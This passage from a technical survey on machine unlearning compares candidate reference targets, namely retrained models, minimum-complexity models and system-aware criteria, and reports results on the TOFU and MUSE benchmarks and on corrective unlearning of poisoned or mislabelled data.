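Some measurements of this effect come from image classifiers. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 both from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They removed 2,500 randomly chosen training images and retrained from each starting point. The classifier got 74.9% of the forgotten images right when retrained from random weights and 84.6% when retrained from pretrained weights. Each figure is within a percentage point of that classifier's accuracy on new images, as expected for images it never saw.

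An unlearned classifier that scores 80% on those images has therefore forgotten too little by the first reference and too much by the second. The choice of reference made no difference when Tang and colleagues removed five whole classes of trees, because both retrained classifiers then scored 0%.

The starting point also determines whether it makes sense to compare parameters. Two classifiers retrained from random weights had parameter vectors almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.005. For classifiers retrained from the same pretrained weights, Tang and colleagues compared the changes from those weights and found a similarity of about 0.69. But the original classifier, which had forgotten nothing, also had a similarity of 0.69 with the retrained one, so even with a shared starting point this measure could not distinguish a model that had forgotten from one that had not.

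### The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, 20 for each author. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors do not exist, the base model cannot have read about them. The main score, forget quality, uses the truth ratio, the probability of the correct answer relative to incorrect ones. A statistical test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, and a high p-value means that the test found no significant difference between them.

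MUSE uses real text, including news articles, and has six criteria. *Position* points out that MUSE's privacy criterion compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but under its two memorisation criteria, less overlap with the true text is always better. In Luong and Chen's tests on news articles, the retrained model scored 0.202 for reproducing forgotten text and 0.328 for answering questions about it. Gradient ascent scored zero on both, and also on questions about the retained articles, because it had destroyed the model.

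*Position* also notes that several later papers use TOFU without a retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would score very well by that standard.

### The same training stages in four orders

The path-dependence theorem covers only linear models and long runs of gradient ascent. To test language models over shorter runs, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets:

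- 4,000 general instructions with responses
- the 4,000 TOFU questions
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

The experiment used four versions of each model, trained on the refusals first, second, third or last. The other three datasets always came in the same order. Every version then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. The forget score is the average fall in the log-probability of the trained refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The table gives the scores under gradient ascent.

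| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 14.851 | 0.475 | 5.330 | 0.119 |
| Second | 5.341 | 7.203 | 0.330 | 10.082 | 1.368 |
| Third | 6.346 | 8.217 | 0.621 | 8.143 | 2.704 |
| Last | 0.178 | 2.920 | 0.146 | 0.547 | −0.855 |

A fall of 7.893 in the natural logarithm of a probability divides the probability by about 2,700, and a fall of 0.178 divides it by only 1.2. The two largest models have smaller scores partly because Yu and colleagues halved the learning rate for them. The negative score for the 14B Qwen means that refusals became more likely on average. One possible reason is that probability shifted from the trained wording to its rephrasings.

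Yu and colleagues also tested two other local methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent that slows down as the answer being forgotten becomes less likely than it was in the original model. SimNPO does the same without reference to the original model. The version that had learned the refusals last forgot least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The two exceptions were the small Qwen and the 14B Qwen, both with SimNPO. Yu and colleagues mention only the first.

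The forgetting is probably slow because a model fits its most recent material best. Yu and colleagues suggest that the fall in the learning rate towards the end of each stage leaves the last version closely optimised for the refusals. A better fit makes the gradients smaller, so gradient ascent starts slowly. But the initial fit does not explain everything, since some versions of the two smaller Llama models started with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

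The order also affected what else the models lost. After gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy (higher is better) ranged from 0.121 to 0.362 across the four versions of the 13B Llama, and from −0.225 to 0.059 for the 14B Qwen. Versions that forgot slowly often lost less of their other abilities, but not always. When Yu and colleagues raised the learning rate for the small Qwen, the version that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly but also lost the most other knowledge.

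Most of these results come from a single run, but Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the small Qwen with four random seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened. Recent material was also forgotten most slowly under a second learning-rate schedule. The pattern held at all the other learning rates tested for the small Qwen, but only at the larger ones for a Llama model.

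In a smaller experiment, the order of training determined whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppressed another. Yu and colleagues trained a 3B Llama on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained on the three kinds of response in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. Both wordings became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four, the untargeted wording remained more likely than the refusal.

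### What the four orders can show

All four versions of a model have the same retrained counterpart, so if an unlearning recipe leaves them far apart, they cannot all be close to that counterpart.

But Yu and colleagues did not train the counterpart, so we can't tell from their scores which version came closest to it. A forget score of 7.893 may be far too high, and 0.178 may be too low or about right, depending on how often the base model refuses after the other three stages. The results also don't rule out that a developer who knew the target could reach it by choosing a different stopping point for each version, for example by running gradient ascent for longer on one that forgets slowly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the same recipe for every model, but weaker evidence that local methods cannot reach the target.

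### Forgetting without a target

Luong and Chen used several methods to unlearn 5% of TOFU from a 1B Llama model, running each method for ten epochs at five learning rates. They then used a privacy-leakage score to measure how far each resulting model was from a retrained one.

The score comes from a membership attack that ranks texts by how likely they seem to have been in the model's training data. It is the percentage difference between the attack's result on the unlearned model and its result on the retrained one, so a score of 0 matches retraining. Suppose the attack on the retrained model ranks a forgotten text below an unseen one 60% of the time. If unlearning raises this to 90%, the score is +50. If the attack always ranks forgotten texts above unseen ones, as it does before unlearning, the score is −100.

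| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| WGA | −100 | −94 | −28 | +36 | +54 |
| RMU | −98 | −41 | +50 | +50 | +46 |
| SimNPO | −100 | −100 | −99 | −99 | −95 |
| SHIFT | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

WGA is gradient ascent with different weights for different tokens, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten text. SHIFT is Luong and Chen's own method. The first three methods go from forgetting too little to forgetting too much as the learning rate rises, and nothing in their losses stops them at zero.

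NPO's loss shows why slowing down is not enough. Let r be the forgotten answer's current probability divided by its original probability. Compared with plain gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the gradient by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant, which Luong and Chen set to 0.1. This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. When the answer has become a thousand times less likely, it is still about 0.67. It approaches zero only as r does, and it does not depend on the probability that a retrained model would give the answer.

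A common aggregate score makes the problem worse because it combines a measure of remaining usefulness with a measure of forgetting that treats more forgetting as always better. The retrained model scores 0.641, while WGA scores 0.692 at the highest learning rate, where its privacy leakage is +54. A developer who chose the learning rate by this score would therefore prefer a model that had forgotten much more than the target.

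Forget quality compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but a model can pass the test whether it gives the forgotten answers more or less probability than the retrained model does. Tang and colleagues tested UNMERGE, which estimates the part of the fine-tuning change due to D_f and subtracts it, on a 3B Llama that had to forget 10% of TOFU. The retrained model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.124, compared with 0.200 for UNMERGE and 0.037 for RMU. The p-values were 0.131 for UNMERGE and 0.094 for RMU, so the test distinguished neither from the retrained model at the usual 5% level. Tang and colleagues tuned UNMERGE using the retrained model's values but ran RMU with default settings.

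### How forgetting too much reveals the deleted data

An unusually low probability for correct answers can reveal a deletion in a language model, just as an unusually high error rate can in an image classifier. If a model assigns a probability of about 0.1 to correct answers about most unseen authors, but only 0.001 to correct answers about one author, someone with a list of names can guess that the developer removed that author.

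In the image experiments of Tang and colleagues, random relabelling of the 2,500 forgotten images, starting from the classifier trained from random weights, brought accuracy on them to 69.8%, close to the retrained classifier's 74.9%. But membership attacks distinguished the forgotten images from retained ones with 87% accuracy, compared with 68% after retraining. The relabelling had made the forgotten images easier to tell apart from retained ones than if the network had never seen them.

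### Training towards an estimate of the retrained model

SHIFT is meant to avoid overshooting by training the model towards predictions extrapolated by the shrink-and-refit procedure. In each of four rounds in the main experiments, Luong and Chen moved a copy of the model halfway back to θ_b, refitted the copy for 16 steps and trained the model towards the resulting predictions for four epochs. In the first round, they used the change without extrapolating it.

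The shrink-and-refit step recovers most of the true gap in the forgotten answers, but it also changes answers about authors the model has never seen. To see where the two effects differ, Luong and Chen measured the range within which predictions normally change for unseen authors. Changes fell outside this range at about 31% of token positions in forgotten answers, compared with about 6% for a second group of unseen authors. SHIFT limits the effect on other text by applying the extrapolated predictions only to forgotten answers.

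Luong and Chen tested SHIFT and eleven other methods on three sizes of Llama and three sizes of forget set. They measured each method's average difference from the retrained model across four statistics, such as the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. SHIFT's average difference was 0.019, and the next best method, NPO, had 0.071. SHIFT was the closest in eight of the nine settings. But TOFU's test gave SHIFT an average log₁₀ p-value of −2.07 (p ≈ 0.009), so the test could usually distinguish SHIFT's models from the retrained ones.

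The comparison favours SHIFT because the other methods ran at a default learning rate of 0.00001, at which most of them stop short of the target, and trained for ten epochs rather than SHIFT's sixteen. At twice that learning rate, NPO's privacy leakage is +8 and SHIFT's is −23, so a well-tuned NPO can be closer to the retrained model on that measure. Even at that rate, SHIFT's answers were more like the retrained model's. On half of the forgotten authors, the overlap between SHIFT's answers and the true answers was 0.365, compared with 0.372 for the retrained model and 0.288 for NPO.

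SHIFT's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to training length. When Luong and Chen doubled the training length at the higher learning rate, NPO settled at a leakage of +24 and WGA rose to +52. SHIFT approached zero without crossing it, and its distance from the retrained model stayed below 0.02. At the two lowest learning rates, however, SHIFT also stops far short, so a developer still has to make sure it has trained long enough.

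It is less clear whether the method works for the reason the theory gives. The refit on D_r should distinguish the retrained model from the base model, but leaving it out hardly changed the result at the default learning rate, where the distance was 0.015 without it and 0.016 with it. At twice the learning rate, the refit reduced the distance from 0.011 to 0.006. TOFU may be a weak test of the refit because its fictional authors are unrelated. Learning about the retained authors teaches a model little about the forgotten ones, so the base model's predictions may already be close to the retrained model's.

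On the news articles in MUSE, SHIFT removed some traces of the forgotten text much better than others.

| Model | Reproducing forgotten text | Knowledge of forgotten text | Knowledge of retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.555 |
| Retrained | 0.202 | 0.328 | 0.560 |
| SHIFT | 0.235 | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| RMU | 0.276 | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| NPO | 0.441 | 0.627 | 0.496 |

SHIFT closed about 91% of the gap to retraining in verbatim reproduction but only about 23% of the gap in knowledge. RMU closed 80% and 58% of these gaps, respectively, but lost more of the retained knowledge than SHIFT did. A developer who checked only whether the model could recite the articles would overestimate how much knowledge SHIFT had removed.

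Luong and Chen also tested whether the unlearned models still resembled the retrained one after further training. They fine-tuned each TOFU model, including the retrained one, on half of the forgotten authors and tested it on the other half. SHIFT remained the closest to the retrained model at all six strengths of this attack, though sometimes by as little as 0.001. They also measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer given less of it. RMU started at 0.029, below the retrained model's 0.060, so it appeared to have forgotten more. After a mild attack it rose to 0.195, while the retrained model reached only 0.070 and SHIFT 0.065.

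## Arguments about which target suits which purpose

Closeness to a retrained model is a good score only if the developer needs a retrained model. Whether they do depends on why the data must be removed, and researchers disagree about this in ways that experiments cannot settle.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two different problems. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples. Its reference is a model trained on D_r, as in the (ε,δ) definition. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The reference for unlearning is a model trained on D without D_c, the set of all examples in D that show the concept.

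Suppose D contains 5,000 photographs of cats and D_f contains 50 of them. Untraining should give a model trained on the other 4,950, which still recognises cats, whereas unlearning should give a model trained without any examples of cats. The two goals coincide only if D_f contains every example of the concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues judge how much untraining should change a model by using a memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. The score is the probability that a model trained on D predicts an example's label, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a score of 0.02. For a picture of a cat labelled "chair", the score is close to 1. They conclude that the developer can leave the model as it is if all the forgotten examples have very low scores,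 but this isn't always true. If D contains two copies of an unusual photograph, each has a low score because the model can still learn the label from the other, but deleting both may change the prediction completely.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe the ideal result of untraining as the parameters that minimise the loss on D_r alone. In an overparameterized model many parameter settings do this, including θ*, so by this description there would be nothing to do. Their formal definition avoids the problem because it compares distributions of trained models. For unlearning in their sense, the developer must first decide which examples belong to D_c. The question of which minimiser to choose then arises again, because θ* also fits the rest of D.

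Triantafillou and colleagues argue that shared terms would help researchers choose suitable tests, in reply to the objection that each paper could simply state its problem without new vocabulary. For example, a membership attack on the 50 photographs is a fair test of untraining but a weak test of unlearning, because a model can pass it and still recognise every other cat. They also accept that their definition has a limit, because an ability such as detecting edges may come from so many images that no natural D_c exists.

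### Reserving the word for retraining

*Position* separates much the same problems as Triantafillou and colleagues, but proposes reserving "machine unlearning" for what they call untraining, with a precisely specified forget set. Other goals should have names such as suppression, editing or alignment.

One reason is that requests to forget knowledge require policy decisions. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. When the retained data D_r and the training procedure are fixed, retraining determines the model's behavior in such cases without any further decision.

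Another reason to use the retraining standard is that it covers abilities that go beyond the forgotten examples. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical solutions copied from a competitor's model without permission, and its model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company then makes its model refuse the copied questions, a test on those questions would show complete forgetting, but the company would still benefit from the general improvement. Under the retraining standard, the model must also lose that improvement, except for any part that training on D_r alone would have produced.

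Critics can object that retraining a very large model costs too much for the retrained model to serve as a reference. *Position* answers that a goal can be well defined even if it can't be reached, and allows a stated substitute, such as the last model saved before D_f entered training. That substitute can be poor, because it also lacks what the model would have learned from retained data in the same stage of training.

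Yu and colleagues suggest that one option is to give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearning by its practical effects, because local methods cannot guarantee retrain equivalence for every training history and methods that need retained data are hard to scale. This gives a developer without access to D_r a good reason to choose another goal, but a weaker reason to keep calling the result "unlearning", since readers would still take the word to mean a match with retraining.

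Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, report an objection from earlier work that a developer who retrains might choose different settings, such as another learning rate, and get a different distribution of models. An unlearning method could then score lower for failing to match one arbitrary choice of settings. The definition in *Position* addresses this by fixing the training procedure. But if the developer tuned the settings on all of D, the forgotten data influenced them, and retraining with them does not remove that influence.

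The simplest-model definition of Block and colleagues does not always qualify as machine unlearning by this standard. For example, if the original model is (1, 1, 7) and nobody asks to delete anything, the simplest-model definition would still replace it with (1, 1, 0), the shortest model that fits both training points. The retraining standard would leave the model's distribution unchanged. The two agree if the original training also selects the model with the smallest R.

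### Targets that depend on what the system stores

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the usual standard protects against an unrealistic attacker who knows every retained example. They instead consider an attacker who can see at most what the system stores after the deletion.

Let I(D, D_f) be that stored state, after the system has learned from D and processed a request to delete D_f. It includes the model and any saved examples or statistics. An algorithm achieves system-aware (ε,δ)-unlearning if every dataset D has a subset D′ such that, for every forget set D_f and every set S of possible states,

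Pr[I(D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(D′∖D_f, ∅) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here D′∖D_f is D′ without the forgotten examples, and ∅ is an empty deletion request. The subset D′ may depend on D but must be the same for every possible request. It can't be arbitrary, because when nobody deletes anything, a system trained on D must look like one trained on D′. If D′ is all of D and the system stores only the model, the definition reduces to the usual one.

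A system-aware target need not fit D_r. Suppose a maximum-margin classifier is trained on the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 2), all with label +1. The shortest vector with every margin at least 1 is (1, 1). The third input has a margin of 1.5 and does not affect the result, so the system can store only the first two, which form D′. If the developer then deletes (0, 1), retraining on both remaining inputs gives (1, 0.75), but training on the one remaining stored input gives (1, 0). The system-aware target is (1, 0), even though it puts the retained input (−0.5, 2) in the wrong class.

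Lu and colleagues reply that the attacker could not know that (−0.5, 2) was ever in the data, because the system never stored it. They also offer a theorem that D′∖D_f reveals no more about D_f than D_r does, as measured by mutual information. The theorem fails in this example. Suppose the forgotten input was either (0, 1) or (2, 2), with equal probability. D_r is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal which input was forgotten. But the system stored both retained inputs if the forgotten input was (2, 2) and only one if it was (0, 1), so the stored data do reveal it. The proof assumes that D_r determines which retained examples belong to D′, but here that also depends on the forgotten example. The theorem would hold if the system kept each example with a fixed probability, whatever the example contained.

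Deletion takes much less storage and computation under the weaker standard. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning in the usual sense requires a linear classifier to store the whole dataset. Their own algorithm stores an example only if the inputs already stored do not cover its direction well. For n examples with d input values each, the number stored grows like d·n^κ·log n, where the developer chooses κ between 0 and 1. With a million examples, d = 10 and κ = 0.5, that is about 140,000, up to a constant factor. Deleting an example that was not stored requires no change.

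With this criterion, the developer largely determines the target when designing the system, before any request arrives. The criterion suits a service that trains on private data and actually discards what it doesn't use. It is a poor fit for a model trained on public web pages, since an attacker may already have the pages the system discarded.

### Privacy of a deleted record

A published model protects a deleted record only if, for fixed retained data D_r, the model does not depend on the deleted data D_f. The simplest-model definition and retraining can both meet this condition, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other.

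The choice of target depends on whether the deletion itself should stay secret. Suppose a developer normally publishes whatever model training produces, but after a deletion publishes the shortest model that fits the retained data. An observer who notices the change learns that someone requested a deletion, though not what the deleted record contained. If unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones, the observer cannot tell that there was a request. Matching the distribution of retrained models therefore protects privacy better than the other targets do.

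Kurmanji and colleagues use a simpler test, which requires only that the model's error on the forgotten examples match that of a retrained model. They estimate that error without retraining. Their method, SCRUB, saves a copy of the model after every epoch. At the end, the developer measures the final model's error on new examples of the same kind as the forgotten ones, then goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forgotten examples is closest to that figure. This gives gradient-based unlearning a stopping point.

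No choice of target protects a record if the attacker also kept the original model, because that model still reveals the gap z however well the developer retrains. For this reason, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that the developer takes the original model offline as soon as the new one is ready, which is impossible for a developer who has released the parameters for download.

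The legal duty is less clear than the mathematical condition. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine learning researchers often take Article 17 of the GDPR to cover trained models as well as stored data, although this is still debated. The paper also distinguishes between removing a record's influence and preventing a model from producing the record's contents. If a deleted record contains a person's address and a retained news article gives the same address, even a perfectly retrained model may reveal it. Ensuring that the model never gives out the address requires restricting its outputs.

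### Repair of false or poisoned data

When the forgotten data are false, the target must give correct answers on the inputs that the false data affected, without getting worse elsewhere. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, point out that privacy is not a requirement here. A trace of a false label in the parameters does no harm if the predictions are right.

If the developer has found all the false data, the model retrained on D_r is a good target, but the developer doesn't have to match it. A measure R that leads to more accurate predictions is better, even if ordinary training would have reached a different model. Block and colleagues' sine-curve task tests this kind of repair.

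Developers rarely find all the false data, so Goel and colleagues assume that D_f is only a sample of the manipulated examples and that the rest remain in D_r. In one test, they added a small pattern of white pixels to some training images and changed their labels to a single class, so that the network would assign any image with the pattern to that class. In another, they swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining failed to remove the effects of manipulating just 1% of the training data, even when the developer knew 80% of the manipulated examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer knows less than 80% of the data to be forgotten.

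If a developer finds only some of the false records, every model that fits the retained data can still be wrong. Suppose the model is linear and overparameterized, and the true label is always 1. D contains one correct record, (1, 0, 0) with label 1, and two false ones, (1, 1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 2, 0) with label 3. The developer finds and deletes only the record with label 3. Every model that fits the remaining two records, D_r, has 1 as its first two weights, so it still predicts 3 for the deleted input. Choosing a different R or starting point doesn't help, because every model that fits D_r makes this mistake, and the right model doesn't fit D_r.

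When the goal is to remove the effects of manipulated data, the reference is a model trained without any of that data, which is why Triantafillou and colleagues class this problem as unlearning and not untraining. The developer must generalise from the manipulated examples they know about to the ones they don't. Selective synaptic dampening removed the effect of a pixel pattern when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images, but it lowered overall test accuracy considerably and failed completely on swapped labels. Goel and colleagues warn that the task may be impossible when few manipulated examples are known and the manipulation is well hidden.

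To remove biases, Kurmanji and colleagues propose aiming for the highest possible error on the forgotten examples, a goal Alon and Dar also tested. A model can meet this goal and still be wrong, for example by answering "table" for a cat whose forgotten label was "chair".

### Removal of a body of knowledge

For a dangerous skill or a copyrighted character, the target must be unable to use the skill or reproduce the character, even when users ask in unexpected ways. Retraining on D_r does not ensure this. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, but the model might still produce something that resembles him by generalising from other data. Similarly, there is no fixed list of training examples that contains "how to synthesize a toxic molecule".

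In many language-model experiments, a model retrained on the retained data D_r is even less useful as a reference. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may not have been part of the training data D. D_r is then the same as D, so the retrained model would have the same knowledge as the original.

If the developer can list all the examples that teach the knowledge, the best reference is a model trained without those examples, from a starting point that never saw them. Luong and Chen offer a way to estimate such a model, but it works only for knowledge learned in fine-tuning. The simplest-model definition is too imprecise for this purpose because it drops everything the remaining data do not require, even if it is useful, and keeps any dangerous knowledge they do require.

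If no such list exists, the developer has to specify what the model may not do and test whether people can still get it to do it. *Position* would call this suppression or alignment. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it can be complete, because a restriction on outputs cannot control how people combine and use harmless-looking answers. This is a reason to make modest claims about suppression, but it doesn't make retraining on D_r a better target, because a retrained model may have the dangerous ability without any restriction on its outputs.

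### The candidates compared

The table applies to overparameterized models. An "outsider" is someone who has the published model and D_r but doesn't control the training. If a check depends on the procedure, the outsider must be able to observe the procedure itself, because a developer may be able to forge a training log.

| Candidate | Unique? | Depends on D_r alone? | Computable without retraining? | Agrees with training? | Can an outsider check it? |
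|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any retain-only minimiser | No | No; θ* is one | Yes; θ* needs no work | Not in general | Yes, from the loss on D_r, but this says nothing about forgetting |
| Minimum-complexity model | Only if R has one minimiser | Yes, if it is unique and R does not use D_f | Exactly in linear models; approximately in most networks | In linear models with a matching R; not guaranteed in networks | In linear models, given R; hard in networks |
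| Model that training would reach from a stated start | Yes, with the random seed and settings fixed | Yes, if the start and settings do not use D_f | Exactly in linearized models; otherwise an estimate | Yes, by definition | Only by repeating the training |
| Distribution of retrained models | Yes, as a distribution | Yes, if the procedure does not use D_f | Approximately, with proofs mainly for strongly convex losses | Yes, by definition | Not from one model; the procedure must be open |
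| System-aware criterion | No; it depends on D′ | No; D_f can affect which retained examples are in D′ | Often; the system retrains only on stored examples | With training on D′∖D_f, not always on D_r | Only by inspecting the procedure and everything stored |
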